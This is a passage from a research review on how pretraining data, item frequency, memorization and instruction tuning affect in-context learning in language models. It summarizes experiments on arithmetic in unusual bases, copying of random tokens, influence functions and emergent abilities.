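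The result for questions and encyclopedias is more surprising, because models trained on only one of these sources had little few-shot ability on most tasks. On a reading test, those two models scored 19.0 and 11.9, while a model trained on both sources scored 61.0. Shin and colleagues suggest that a mixture makes the model learn to predict many kinds of text, which could help it generalize to new tasks. But variety alone is not enough, since a model trained on both forums and news was still a poor few-shot learner. The amount of text was not decisive either. The model trained on the public datasets, which contained only 6 billion tokens, did better on most of the tests than models trained on over 70 billion tokens of news or forum posts.

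One result is much more consistent with the retrieval of on-topic material. About 2.5 per cent of the question-and-answer text was questions about English, often including the same sentence in Korean and English. The model trained on this text did poorly on most few-shot tasks, but it translated Korean to English better than the other six models trained on a single source. Its BLEU score was only 6.8, but the sentence pairs are a plausible source of its limited ability.

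*A Framework for Quantifying How Pre-Training and Context Benefit In-Context Learning* (2025) also argues that training on similar tasks improves in-context accuracy. It further trained GPT-2 on labelled datasets, several of them about hateful or offensive language, then tested the model on related ones. Labelled datasets teach the categories much more directly than ordinary text on the same subject, so this evidence does not conflict with the Korean results.

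### Rare items that appear in clusters

The importance of rare words had a precedent in an experiment that used images instead of language. In *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Chan, Santoro and colleagues (2022) trained small transformers on images of handwritten characters from many alphabets. Each training sequence contained eight labeled images and then a final image whose label the model had to predict. Each character kept the same label throughout training, so the model could succeed by memorizing labels in its weights. In some sequences, which the researchers call bursty, the final character also appeared three times among the earlier images, so the model could instead copy the label from one of them.

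The test used two characters that had never occurred in training, randomly labeled 0 and 1, with four examples of each. Memorized labels were useless, and guessing would be right half the time. Models did better when more of their training sequences were bursty and when training included more kinds of character, and therefore fewer examples of each. Both conditions were necessary. They make memorizing slow and copying useful. Ordinary text meets them too, since an unusual name may be absent from thousands of documents and then occur ten times in one.

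Copying and memorizing usually competed. A model that became good at one was poor at the other, and some models that had begun by copying shifted to memorizing as training continued. The two could coexist when the frequency of characters followed a Zipf distribution:

p(character of rank x) is proportional to 1 / x^α

With α = 0, every character is equally common, and the models learned to copy but not to memorize. With a large α, a few characters dominated and copying disappeared. At α = 1, close to the value for natural languages, the models memorized the common characters and still used the context for new ones. Recurrent networks, including LSTMs, never did better than guessing on new characters, although LSTMs had outperformed transformers in the artificial language of Xie and colleagues. So the effect of the data also depends on the architecture and the details of the task.

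Chan and colleagues present their results as evidence against the view that language models only draw on examples they saw in training. The models could not retrieve labels for characters they had never seen. But they had seen the labels 0 and 1, and they had been trained many times to find a matching image and repeat its label. They applied this procedure to the new characters, which counts as retrieval under the broadest reading of the term.

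### Repeated patterns in ordinary text

Pretraining text contains few lists of labelled examples, but its sentences often repeat a pattern. In *Parallel Structures in Pre-training Data Yield In-Context Learning*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2024) call two phrases a parallel structure if they follow the same template and both fit in the model's context. In their example, from a passage about infant deaths, one sentence contains "mortality rates again in 2015" and the next begins with "Infant mortality in 2013". Each such pair resembles two demonstrations of a very small task, such as putting a year after a phrase about mortality.

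To find these pairs automatically, Chen and colleagues used the idea that practice on one example of a task should help with another. They trained GPT-2 for one step on the earlier phrase and measured the change in its prediction of the last token of the later phrase:

strength = log p(last token, after the step) − log p(last token, before the step)

They did this for groups of earlier phrases at a time to save computing. They replaced the last token of the later phrase in the strongest pairs with a random token, and continued to pretrain GPT-2 models of four sizes on the altered text. They trained other copies of the models on text with the same number of random replacements in random places. The nine test tasks included changing the tense of a verb, telling synonyms from antonyms and copying a sequence.

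Damaging the parallel structures reduced few-shot accuracy above chance by 51.1 per cent on average, while damage in random places reduced it by 1.5 per cent. When the models were instead fine-tuned on 128 examples of each task, both kinds of damaged model did about equally well. The damage therefore mostly affected their ability to use examples in a prompt, rather than their ability to do the tasks.

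Exact repetition explains only part of the effect. When Chen and colleagues left repeated word sequences intact and damaged the other parallel structures, accuracy fell by 37.9 per cent. Accuracy on the copying task fell by 81.8 per cent, even though the exact repetitions remained. Learning to continue one kind of pattern apparently helps a model continue others. Damaging words that depended on distant context but were not part of a parallel structure reduced accuracy less, by 17.5 per cent.

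The experiment is stronger causal evidence than Han and colleagues' comparison of passages, but it probably overstates the importance of parallel structures. Replacing the expected token with a random one removes a chance to learn the pattern, but it also trains the model to treat patterns in its context as likely to break. The researchers chose this method because it would make the models unlearn what they had already learned. All the models had already been pretrained, and the largest had about 1.6 billion parameters.

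Chen, Luo and Pan (2026), in *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, avoided the first of these problems by making a model skip selected passages during pretraining. They studied the formation of induction heads in Pythia models with 14 to 160 million parameters, using influence functions. An influence function estimates how some measured quantity f would change if a passage had more weight in training:

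influence = −∇f · H⁻¹ ∇L

Here ∇L is the gradient of the loss on the passage, ∇f is the gradient of the measured quantity, and H describes how the loss gradient changes as the weights change. The calculation resembles Han and colleagues' comparison of gradients, but it also corrects for the shape of the loss. In this study, f measured how well an induction head worked.

The most influential passages were highly repetitive. They included XML files, mathematical text in LaTeX, computer code, database rows and meaningless strings such as "AczgAczgAczg". The researchers then repeated the part of pretraining in which the heads form. Skipping the most influential passages, at most 10 per cent of the text, made the heads form later, and duplicating those passages made them form earlier. Skipping or duplicating random passages had almost no effect.

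In-context learning changed along with the heads. The researchers measured it by how much better the models predicted the 500th token of a Wikipedia text than the first 50. This measures in-context learning only in the broad sense of using earlier text, so the result does not show that the same passages would improve sentiment classification from demonstrations. The models reached about the same final level with or without the influential passages, and the heads still developed when the researchers made a model skip 95 per cent of the text for a while. Chen, Luo and Pan conclude that repetitive text speeds up a process that the training text as a whole would produce anyway.

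Repetitive strings are very different from passages that make distant context hard to use. The findings may differ because Chen, Luo and Pan studied models that were only beginning to copy, while Han and colleagues studied a model that could already copy. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (2026) argues more generally that the examples that most influenced a model in the past are not necessarily the best ones to train it on next.

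Text with no subject matter also helps in *Procedural Pretraining* (2026), which reports that training briefly on abstract data generated by algorithms improves later pretraining on language, code and mathematics. This data cannot teach facts about any topic, so the benefit must come from its structure.

### Passages that show a method

A model solving a problem could also depend on documents that show how to solve problems of the same kind. *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ruis, Mozes and colleagues, 2024) looked for such documents by using influence functions to estimate how much each of 5 million pretraining documents affected the answers of two Cohere models, with 7 and 35 billion parameters. Each model answered 40 factual questions and 40 simple mathematical ones, such as calculating (7 − 4) × 7 or the slope of a line between two points.

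For factual questions, the 500 most influential documents contained the answer to 55 per cent of the questions with the smaller model and 30 per cent with the larger one. For mathematical questions, the researchers found the answer among these documents only twice with the smaller model and never with the larger one. However, for 13 of 20 arithmetic questions, they found the result of at least one step in less influential documents they had searched, so the answers were not simply missing from the text.

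The influential documents for mathematics questions often showed a method. For every question about slopes, the 100 documents with the most influence on the larger model included a formula or code for calculating a slope. Documents that helped with one slope question tended to help with others that used different numbers, but there was usually no such relation between factual questions. Code was far more common among the influential documents than in the pretraining text as a whole.

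Ruis and colleagues conclude that the models' reasoning is unlike retrieval. They use "retrieval" to mean recalling an answer, or the steps towards it, from particular documents, so their results count against the narrowest reading set out earlier. A model that learned how to calculate a slope from many documents, and applies the method when a question calls for it, fits the idea of retrieving a whole task very well. The influential documents were on topic, unlike the passages that Han and colleagues selected.

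The prompts may explain the difference. Ruis and colleagues used questions with an instruction and no demonstrations, so their results concern how a model performs a task rather than how it infers one from examples. Their influence calculation also left out the attention layers, which contain the induction heads, and covered only a sample of 5 million pretraining documents. They acknowledge that a few rare documents outside the sample could have mattered more, though they think this unlikely for such simple arithmetic.

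*Which Data Attributes Stimulate Math and Code Reasoning?* (2025) reports a similar pattern in fine-tuning. For a Llama 3 model fine-tuned on mathematics and code together, most of the examples that best improved its mathematics were mathematical, but code also helped noticeably.

### Text that makes a model use its prompt

If certain passages build the ability to learn from a prompt, adding more of them should strengthen that ability. *From Copying to Composition* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tests this with a task that separates copying an example from combining pieces of information. A prompt defines endings for made-up words, where "-or" means big, "-um" means one and "-nak" means many. It then gives "zud-or-um" for one big zud and asks for the form for many big wugs. A model that combines the definitions answers "wug-or-nak", while one that copies the closest example answers "wug-or-um".

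The researchers continued the pretraining of SmolLM2-1.7B, a small open model that usually preferred the copied answer. They first added natural passages that define a term and use it later. After a billion tokens, the model still depended on the closest example and was no better at producing the right form. They then tried replacing 3 per cent of the training text with artificial documents that define endings and include questions whose answers are words with those endings. The model's preference for the copied answer almost disappeared within 50 million tokens, and by the end of training the model nearly always produced the correct form.

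A natural passage may contain a definition that the model doesn't need to predict what follows, whereas the artificial documents repeatedly made the model use the definition. This could also be why Han and colleagues needed gradients to find helpful passages, since how a passage looks is a poor guide to what a model learns from it.

When Yang and colleagues trained five larger models on the artificial documents, the models became almost perfect at word endings but did not reliably improve on other tasks that require combining rules from a prompt. In a separate experiment, the researchers had a language model rewrite real documents as exercises, each with a definition and a question that could be answered only from that definition. Fine-tuning SmolLM2-1.7B on these exercises instead of the original documents raised its accuracy with made-up labels by 17.6 points on a set of questions and by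 17.2 points on encyclopedia entries, neither of which appeared in the exercises. Fine-tuning on the exercises did not improve the model's performance on word endings.

In the made-up-label test, the model did more than recall a familiar task, because it applied what it had practised to new labels and datasets. But a single general procedure for learning from examples should have improved results on both tests. These models seem instead to have learned several separate routines for using a prompt, each from text that the routine helped them predict. If so, a model's ability to follow an unfamiliar rule depends less on having seen the rule in training than on having practised using a prompt in the same way.

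## How far accuracy follows what is common or memorized in the training text

Even within one task, some items appear in a model's training text much more often than others. Many web pages state that 12 times 12 is 144, while many other products seldom appear. If a model answers by reproducing stored text, as in the narrowest version of the retrieval view, its accuracy should follow these differences in frequency, and demonstrations should help mostly with items that appeared in training.

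### Arithmetic with common and rare numbers

Razeghi, Logan and colleagues (2022), in *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning*, compared GPT-J's accuracy in arithmetic with the frequency of numbers in its pretraining text. This text, an 800-gigabyte collection of English documents known as the Pile, is public, so they could count how often each number occurs. They asked questions such as "What is 23 times 18?", with a first number below 100 and a second of at most 50, and calculated a performance gap:

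gap = accuracy on the most frequent tenth − accuracy on the least frequent tenth

They ranked the questions by several measures, including how often the first number occurs in the Pile and how often it occurs within five words of the correct answer. In some tests, they replaced "plus" or "times" with "#", so the model had to infer the operation from the demonstrations.

| Task | Demonstrations | Accuracy | Gap, by first number | Gap, by first number with answer |
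|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplication | 2 | 35.9 | 77.6 | 89.9 |
| Multiplication | 16 | 40.9 | 73.3 | 82.6 |
| Addition | 2 | 88.2 | 16.8 | 21.9 |
| Addition | 16 | 88.6 | 16.4 | 31.0 |
| Addition, written "#" | 2 | 7.8 | 18.1 | 28.3 |
| Addition, written "#" | 16 | 26.2 | 38.5 | 49.9 |

With two demonstrations, GPT-J answered 35.9 per cent of multiplication questions correctly. Its accuracy was 77.6 points higher on questions with the most common first numbers than on those with the rarest, so it got at least 77.6 per cent of the common ones right and at most 22.4 per cent of the rare ones. Extra demonstrations hardly changed this gap.

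The "#" tests pose another problem for the retrieval view. GPT-J added correctly nearly nine times out of ten when the prompt said "plus", so it could do the task. Sixteen consistent demonstrations should easily be enough for a model that infers tasks by Bayes' rule, but with "#" they raised GPT-J's accuracy to only 26.2 per cent. Extra demonstrations also raised accuracy more for common numbers than for rare ones.

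The gap disappeared on one very easy task, converting decades into years, which only requires adding a zero. With 16 demonstrations, GPT-J made no errors. When it converted years into months, its accuracy was 56.7 per cent and the gap was 58.7 points.

Razeghi and colleagues do not claim that frequency caused these differences. Small and round numbers are common in text and also easy to multiply, so differences in difficulty may explain part of the gap.

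### Why a model might do better on common items

The model may have stored the answer, which would be no help with a question whose answer was missing from its training text.

The model may instead have stored a pattern, such as the steps of ordinary decimal addition. The pattern would work for numbers that never occurred together in the training text, but not for problems that need different steps. The model's wrong answers would then tend to be the ones the familiar steps give.

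Or the model may have a general procedure that is less reliable on tokens that were rare in training. A network represents each token by a list of numbers, and training adjusts the list for a rare token less often. Such a procedure should work to some extent on any combination of tokens but make more mistakes with rare ones.

This last explanation fits the arithmetic results poorly. Even the rarer numbers in the test occur millions of times in the Pile. The same first numbers also produced a gap of 77.6 points in multiplication but only 16.8 in addition. Poorly trained tokens should lower accuracy in both, although the same small errors might matter more in a harder calculation.

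Stored answers explain the multiplication results better, because the gap was larger when the ranking took the answer into account. But people probably write down easy products more often than hard ones, which could explain the larger gap too. When Ruis and colleagues traced simple calculations to training documents, the most influential documents almost never contained the answer, which is evidence against stored answers in the models they studied.

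### Test items that GPT-4 could complete

Golchin, Surdeanu and colleagues (2024), in *Memorization in In-Context Learning*, tested more directly for memorized text. They split items from four published datasets into two pieces, gave GPT-4 the first piece and the item's label, and asked for the second piece. They counted an item as memorized if the completion matched the original exactly or nearly. The prompts had 0, 25, 50, 100 or 200 demonstrations, each showing both pieces of another item from the same dataset. They also measured how well GPT-4 classified the same items using ordinary prompts with the same numbers of demonstrations.

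With no demonstrations and no instruction naming the dataset, GPT-4 completed 11 to 16.5 per cent of the items, depending on the dataset. With 25 or 50 demonstrations it completed 18 to 63.5 per cent, and with 100 or 200 it completed 24 to 75 per cent. Removing the labels from the prompt made little difference on most datasets. The table compares the highest completion rates with the correlation between completion and classification accuracy.

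| Dataset | Highest completion rate | Correlation with accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| WNLI (what a pronoun refers to) | 75% | 1.00 |
| DBpedia (type of encyclopedia entry) | about 53% | 0.88 |
| TREC (type of question) | about 40% | 0.91 |
| RTE (whether one sentence follows from another) | 24% | −0.30 |

Demonstrations improved classification on three datasets but not on RTE. Golchin and colleagues therefore suggest that few-shot prompts outperform zero-shot ones when they bring out memorized text at a rate of about 40 per cent or more.

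The correlations are weak evidence for this, because each covers only five prompt sizes. Any two abilities that improve with the first demonstrations and then level off will be strongly correlated across those sizes, even if neither depends on the other.

A model can also complete a test item correctly without having memorized it. In one WNLI item, the first sentence is "Pete envies Martin although he is very successful", and GPT-4 correctly added "Pete is very successful." A few demonstrations show that the second sentence replaces the pronoun with a name, which leaves two likely completions. Part of the increase that Golchin and colleagues attribute to memory may therefore come from in-context learning of a pattern. But GPT-4 also correctly continued the TREC item "How many cubic feet of space does a" with "gallon of water occupy?", which is much harder to guess, so the model had probably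 memorized some of the data.

GPT-4 was also more accurate at classifying the items it could complete than the others, at nearly every prompt size. This is better evidence that memory helps, although items with predictable wording may be easier both to complete and to classify. Remembering an item's text would not by itself reveal its label, and the completion test did not check whether GPT-4 could recall labels.

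### Copying sequences that no text contains

To rule out stored answers, a researcher needs test items that cannot have been in the training text. Niu, Dutta and colleagues (2025), in *Illusion or Algorithm?*, built such items from random tokens. In their simplest task, a sequence occurs once, some unrelated tokens follow, and then the sequence begins again. One prompt is

> Category 40 ids node struction Yolk yes Category 40 ids node

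and the correct next token is "struction". A harder version puts different random tokens inside each copy of the sequence, so the model has to ignore them. In the word-position task, every demonstration pairs a short list with the word at a fixed place in it. If the prompt pairs "red lamp seven" with "lamp" and "cloud spoon fast" with "spoon", then "tree blue nine" should give "blue". The word-content task gives a list one label if it contains a certain word and another label if it contains a different one, and the other words are distractors.

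Two further tasks require knowledge from pretraining. In one, the model translates single common words between languages, such as "dog" into German. In the other, the model must suppose that two countries, such as Canada and Germany, have switched capitals. Given a prompt in which Canada's capital is Berlin, it must answer that Germany's is Ottawa, even though "Ottawa" is not in the prompt and the switch contradicts what the model learned in pretraining.

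They ran 1,000 examples of each task on the Pythia models, which have 14 million to 12 billion parameters, and on several Llama 3 models. The table shows some of the accuracies on the random-token tasks.

| Task | Pythia 410M | Pythia 12B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying a sequence of 10 tokens | 99.3 | 99.9 | 100.0 |
| Copying with 10 random tokens inserted | 45.2 | 70.7 | 93.7 |
| Position: last of four words | 62.6 | 90.1 | 99.1 |
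| Position: second of four words | 12.8 | 22.4 | 40.0 |
| Content: no distractors | 97.5 | 99.4 | 100.0 |
| Content: ten distractors | 65.7 | 66.9 | 71.8 |

The models copied random sequences almost perfectly, which memorized answers cannot explain. Picking the second of four words is as easy to describe as copying, but the largest Pythia model did it correctly only 22.4 per cent of the time, below the 25 per cent expected from random choice. Text often repeats a sequence and rarely requires the second word of a list, so the difference probably reflects how often each operation came up in training.

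### The effect of rare tokens on copying

Niu and colleagues then varied how common the tokens were. Counting every token in the pretraining text would have taken too much computing, so they used each token's position in the model's vocabulary to estimate its frequency. The algorithm that builds the vocabulary merges the most common neighbouring strings of characters first, so earlier tokens tend to be more frequent. The researchers divided the vocabulary into ranges of 1,000 tokens and repeated the copying test with each range. Each range can form 10^30 different ten-token sequences, so practically none of the test sequences can have been in the training text.

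Copying became less accurate as the tokens became rarer. The correlation between accuracy and place in the vocabulary was −0.76 for the largest Pythia model and about −0.70 for the models with 1.4 and 6.9 billion parameters. Squared, these correlations suggest that place in the vocabulary accounts for about half to three fifths of the variation in accuracy across ranges of the vocabulary. They show how consistently accuracy fell, but not by how much.

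Rarity may not be the only reason some tokens are harder to copy. The Pythia models with at least 410 million parameters copied common whole words with 98.6 to 99.9 per cent accuracy, higher than on any range of the vocabulary, even the earliest. Many tokens are fragments of words, and these may be harder to copy than whole words that are equally common.

Niu and colleagues also tracked the effect through pretraining, using Pythia's saved checkpoints. The largest model could hardly copy up to step 512 of 143,000. By step 1,000 it had begun to copy, mostly sequences of common tokens. Across the models, the correlation between accuracy and a token's place in the vocabulary was strongest at about this point, with an absolute value of roughly 0.95. It weakened to about 0.7 by step 20,000 and then stayed there. The gap in accuracy between common and rare tokens also shrank and then levelled off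 above zero, at a similar level in models of different sizes.

They infer that more training or larger models would not remove the effect. This is a strong conclusion to draw from models with at most 12 billion parameters, although accuracy in the Llama models also fell as the tokens became rarer. The other tasks developed differently, with word translation improving gradually with more training and larger models, and accuracy on the swapped capitals fluctuating.

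A further analysis looked for signs of this development inside the largest model. The last step of the network multiplies its internal activity by a matrix to give each token a score. Niu and colleagues broke this matrix into 5,120 independent directions and calculated how strongly each one alone pointed to the correct answer:

score of direction i = vᵢ · x

Here x is the activity before the last step and vᵢ is the direction. On all six tasks, the highest score for any single direction peaked around step 1,000, when copying had just appeared. The number of directions scoring above 0.2 peaked around step 20,000, when the frequency effect settled. The researchers take this as a sign that the same internal changes underlie both, but two things can change at the same stage of training for unrelated reasons.

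Niu and colleagues conclude that in-context learning is neither memorization nor an independent symbolic algorithm, meaning a procedure that works the same way for any tokens. The evidence against memorized answers is convincing. The frequency effect is evidence only against an exact algorithm, since a network with a general copying procedure would still make mistakes if it confused two poorly trained tokens. An unreliable procedure is the explanation of the frequency effect that best fits the copying results. The models may have learned this procedure from repetitions in ordinary text, so the results don't rule out retrieval in its broadest sense.

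### Addition in unfamiliar bases

Random tokens make it possible to vary frequency while keeping the procedure the same. In *Reasoning or Reciting?*, Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) did roughly the reverse by changing the rules of 11 familiar tasks to create what they call counterfactual tasks. One was to add two-digit numbers in bases other than ten. In base 9, for example, 14 + 57 = 72, because 4 + 7 is eleven, which is one nine and two left over, and carrying the one makes the first digit 1 + 5 + 1 = 7.

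The March 2023 version of GPT-4 got every sum right in base 10 but only 23.4 per cent right in base 9 when it answered directly. It named the next number in base 9 correctly 90 per cent of the time, so it had mostly interpreted the instruction correctly. The table gives its accuracy with prompts that encouraged step-by-step reasoning and included worked solutions in any demonstrations.

| Demonstrations | Base 8 | Base 9 | Base 10 | Base 11 | Base 16 |
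|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60.2 | 38.6 | 98.2 | 56.5 | 74.0 |
| 1 | 97.3 | 48.1 | 99.7 | 25.7 | 49.1 |
| 4 | 99.4 | 79.7 | 99.9 | 68.4 | 70.6 |
| 16 | 99.9 | 88.4 | 99.9 | 86.9 | 88.7 |

GPT-4's accuracy in each base seems to have depended on how often addition in that base appears in text, as one would expect if it had stored patterns. It did better in base 8 than in base 9, even though base 9 is closer to base 10. Base 8 is more common because programmers use it. Rare tokens cannot explain the difference in accuracy between bases 9 and 10, because both use the same digits.

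Wu and colleagues also tested addition with longer numbers. With four digits and no demonstrations, GPT-4 was right 83.4 per cent of the time in base 10 and 14.6 per cent in base 9. They suggest that accuracy in base 10 fell slowly as the numbers got longer because the model had memorized the answers. But there are 81 million pairs of four-digit numbers, and the training text seems unlikely to have included most of their sums. A well-practised method of addition would also explain the result.

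The models lost accuracy on the other counterfactual tasks too. For example, GPT-4 solved 82.5 per cent of a set of programming problems in ordinary Python but only 40.5 per cent in a version that numbers list positions from one instead of zero. Accuracy on most of the changed tasks was still above chance, and it was usually higher in models that did better on the originals. Wu and colleagues therefore drew a more moderate conclusion than some researchers, who cite such failures as evidence that models lack general reasoning ability.

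Sixteen worked demonstrations raised GPT-4's accuracy on base-9 addition from 38.6 to 88.4 per cent. A model that had stored only decimal addition could not have improved this much without learning from the prompt. But base-9 addition certainly occurs on the web, so the demonstrations may have helped GPT-4 use a rare method already in its training text. Wu and colleagues chose conditions less common than the usual ones and did not try to find any that were absent from the training text.

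### Unfamiliar bases in later reasoning models

Later models that reason at length can often add in unusual bases, but the smaller ones do not always use this ability. In *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?*, Nguyen, Shojaee and colleagues (2026) gave Wu and colleagues' addition prompt to small models trained on the output of DeepSeek's larger ones. Starting a model's reasoning with a word such as "Okay" tended to make it check its steps and improved its results by up to 60 per cent.

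In one example, an 8-billion-parameter model had to add 66 and 50 in base 7. By default it answered 116, the ordinary decimal sum, even though it had correctly worked out that the second digit should be 4. When its reasoning began with "Okay", it checked the sum in two ways and correctly answered 146. The wrong answer seems to come from a stored pattern or a stored sum, but the correct answer shows that the model also had a procedure for base 7 and didn't need demonstrations to learn it.

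Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?*, tested eight open reasoning models with up to 120 billion parameters on arithmetic with numbers of one to ten digits. Each model had 32 attempts at every problem. All the models solved every base-10 addition problem at least once, but they failed every attempt on an average of 40 per cent of the base-7 multiplication problems.

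Models sometimes solved far more problems when given repeated attempts. On three-digit base-7 addition, the smallest model was right 8 per cent of the time on its first attempt but solved 98 per cent of the problems within 32 attempts. It evidently had a usable procedure that usually failed. In base-7 multiplication, the share of problems that one 7-billion-parameter model never solved rose from 6 per cent at three digits to 74 per cent at four. A model that lacked the method would have failed at three digits too. Errors probably accumulated over the longer calculation, though the limit of 10,240 tokens per answer may also have cut some attempts short.

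The leading models of late 2026 are much stronger than these, and two-digit addition in base 9 is unlikely to be difficult for them. A useful test of the newer models would need rules that are rarer in training text than arithmetic in another number base.

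## The claim that emergent abilities are in-context learning plus memory

On some tasks, accuracy stays near the level of guessing as models get larger, then rises steeply. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, call an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating the smaller models' scores.

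One example is a test of three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication. Scores were close to zero in GPT-3 models with fewer than 13 billion parameters and in Google's LaMDA models with fewer than 68 billion, then rose sharply. Another test, Word in Context, asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Given one demonstration, the largest GPT-3 model did no better than guessing, and Brown and colleagues suspected that the network's design was the cause. PaLM, which has the same general design but 540 billion parameters, later did better than guessing.

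Such jumps are hard to explain on the retrieval view. Wei and colleagues point out that pretraining does not explicitly include these few-shot tasks. If making a model larger is enough to let it do a new task, larger models may have acquired a general ability to reason and not just learned more tasks. A defender of retrieval could reply that the smaller models saw the same tasks in pretraining but failed to learn them.

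Part of the suddenness may come from the scoring. Suppose an answer has five tokens and counts as correct only if all five are right. If a model gets each token right with probability p, independently of the others, then

accuracy = p⁵

If a model gets each token of a five-token answer right with independent probability p, it gets the whole answer right with probability p⁵. As p rises from 0.5 to 0.8 to 0.95, accuracy on whole answers rises from 3 to 33 to 77 per cent, so steady progress on single tokens can look like a jump. Wei and colleagues recognized this problem, but they also found jumps on classification tasks, where an answer can't be partly correct.

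*Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025) surveys the dispute that followed. Some researchers found that GPT-3's progress in arithmetic looked smooth when nearly correct answers earned partial credit. Berti and colleagues object that partial credit is a poor measure of arithmetic, since a model that answers 2724 instead of 9724 gets only one token wrong but is off by 7,000. They also describe a 2026 experiment in which researchers trained 200 to 250 small transformers of each size from different random starting points. Near the critical size, the models split into a group that succeeded and a group that failed. The share of successes grew smoothly with size, although the most common result changed abruptly. A single series of models can therefore show a real jump even when the probability of success rises gradually.

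### The reduction to in-context learning

*Are Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models Just In-Context Learning?* (Lu et al., 2024) explains the new abilities of larger models as in-context learning combined with memory and knowledge of language. Lu and colleagues accepted that larger models can do more but denied that this requires a new ability to reason.

According to Berti and colleagues, the experiments covered 22 tasks and four model families (GPT-3, T5, LLaMA and Falcon). Without demonstrations, the models were barely better than guessing on all but two tasks. These were Hindu Knowledge, whose questions a model can answer from memory, and Nonsense Word Grammar, which tests knowledge of grammar, not reasoning.

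Large base models can do some of the other tasks if the prompt contains demonstrations. Bonial and colleagues, who draw heavily on the 2024 paper, give the example of a puzzle in which the model must work out which of five books on a shelf is leftmost, using clues such as "The blue book is to the left of the gray book." They report that base models need demonstrations to solve such puzzles, while instruction-tuned models can solve them from the question alone. They also report that, across about 1,000 experiments, there was heavy overlap between the tasks base models could do with demonstrations and the tasks instruction-tuned models could do without them.

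Lu and colleagues inferred that the same process operates in both cases. On their account, instruction tuning teaches a model to respond to an ordinary request as a base model responds to demonstrations. In-context learning improves as models grow, and at some size it becomes good enough for a particular task. The model then appears to have gained a new ability, but in their view it has not developed a separate capacity for reasoning.

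### Five ways to present a task

Bigoulaeva, Tayyar Madabushi and Gurevych, who wrote the 2024 paper with two others, examined the overlap more closely in *The Inherent Limits of Pretrained LLMs* (2025). They instruction-tuned 90 models from the base versions of LLaMA-2 7B, LLaMA-2 13B and Mistral 7B. Because they did the tuning themselves, they could control which tasks it included. Each training set had 20,000 examples from a mixture of 37 tasks, in the style of Google's FLAN collection of tasks phrased as instructions. They compared five settings.

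| Setting | Model that answers | Demonstrations in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Base direct | Base | None |
| Gold pipeline | Base | Correct ones from the task's own training data |
| FLAN direct | Tuned to follow instructions | None |
| SampleGen direct | Tuned to write demonstrations and then answer | None |
| SampleGen pipeline | Base | Ones written by the SampleGen model |

The SampleGen pipeline separates two abilities that instruction tuning might improve, recognizing a task and solving it. The tuned model has to recognize the task well enough to write suitable demonstrations, and the base model then has to produce the answer. A good score would show that tuning helped with recognizing the task, and that the base model could solve it when given those demonstrations.

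The table gives average scores for LLaMA-2 13B on eight of the 21 test tasks. The tuning data included SNLI and tasks similar to QNLI. SNLI and QNLI are both about whether one text follows from, or answers, another. The tuning data did not include the other six tasks.

| Task | Guessing | Base, no demonstrations | Base, correct demonstrations | Base, generated demonstrations | FLAN, no demonstrations |
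|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social situations (SocialIQA) | 33 | 36.9 | 63.7 | 54.1 | 61.1 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 25 | 0.7 | 58.2 | 52.0 | 51.0 |
| Logical deduction | 20 | 18.9 | 28.7 | 21.2 | 26.6 |
| Strange Stories | 50 | 37.6 | 52.6 | 39.8 | 50.2 |
| Causal judgement | 50 | 46.9 | 50.2 | 46.5 | 46.5 |
| Tracking seven objects | 14 | 14.6 | 14.0 | 15.2 | 13.2 |
| SNLI | 33 | 33.9 | 37.0 | 35.9 | 80.7 |
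| QNLI | 50 | 51.5 | 51.3 | 48.4 | 61.7 |

Of the six tasks outside the tuning data, the FLAN model succeeded on the same ones as the base model given correct demonstrations. On social situations and school mathematics, the base model scored far higher with demonstrations than without, even when the SampleGen model wrote them. Bigoulaeva and colleagues report a statistically significant correlation between base and tuned performance in all three models. They conclude that instruction tuning extends a base model's abilities towards the tasks used in tuning and does not create fundamentally new ones.

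They also made the prompts harder. Convoluted wording affected base and tuned models in similar ways. Translating the wording of the SocialIQA prompts into Scottish Gaelic lowered the average score in every setting to between 33 and 35 per cent, about the level of guessing. Replacing informative labels such as "Premise" with "Input 1" generally lowered scores in both kinds of model. These results are consistent with both kinds of model depending on pretraining, but two models using quite different processes could also fail on a prompt that neither can process.

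### How much the correlation shows

Bigoulaeva and colleagues used Spearman's rank correlation, which compares how two settings order the tasks from highest score to lowest. If there are n tasks and d is the difference between a task's two ranks, then

ρ = 1 − 6 Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

For LLaMA-2 13B, the FLAN model's average scores on the 21 tasks have a correlation of about 0.68 with the base model's scores when the base model is given correct demonstrations. The correlation is still about 0.46 when the base model is given no demonstrations, although it could then do hardly any of the tasks. Some of this agreement comes from the tasks themselves. Guessing scores about 50 on a two-way choice and 14 on a seven-way choice, and even a good translation has a fairly low BLEU score, so the scores of almost any two models would rank the tasks somewhat alike. Comparing improvements over guessing would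 be a fairer test.

Agreement on the six tasks outside the tuning data is also weaker evidence than it seems, because on three of them no setting scored more than a few points above guessing. Models of this size could not do those tasks, and two models that both fail at a task may still have different limits.

On SNLI, the FLAN model scored 80.7, while the base model with demonstrations scored 37.0. Bigoulaeva and colleagues expected tuned models to do better on tasks close to their tuning data, and tested this by tuning models on different mixtures. Accuracy on QNLI was 54.3 per cent after tuning on text-generation tasks alone, 66.3 per cent after tuning on other kinds of language task as well, and 74.4 per cent when the mixture included QNLI itself. The trend was not statistically significant, which they attribute to the small number of test tasks. Their conclusion is therefore compatible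 with a tuned model doing things that its base version cannot do from a few demonstrations, if the tuning taught it to do them.

The FLAN version of Mistral 7B often added unwanted text and sometimes marked every answer option with an emoji, which made its answers hard to score. It scored 1.9 on GSM8K, while the base version with demonstrations scored 62.3. Bigoulaeva and colleagues also acknowledge that some test questions may have been in the models' pretraining text, which the developers did not publish.

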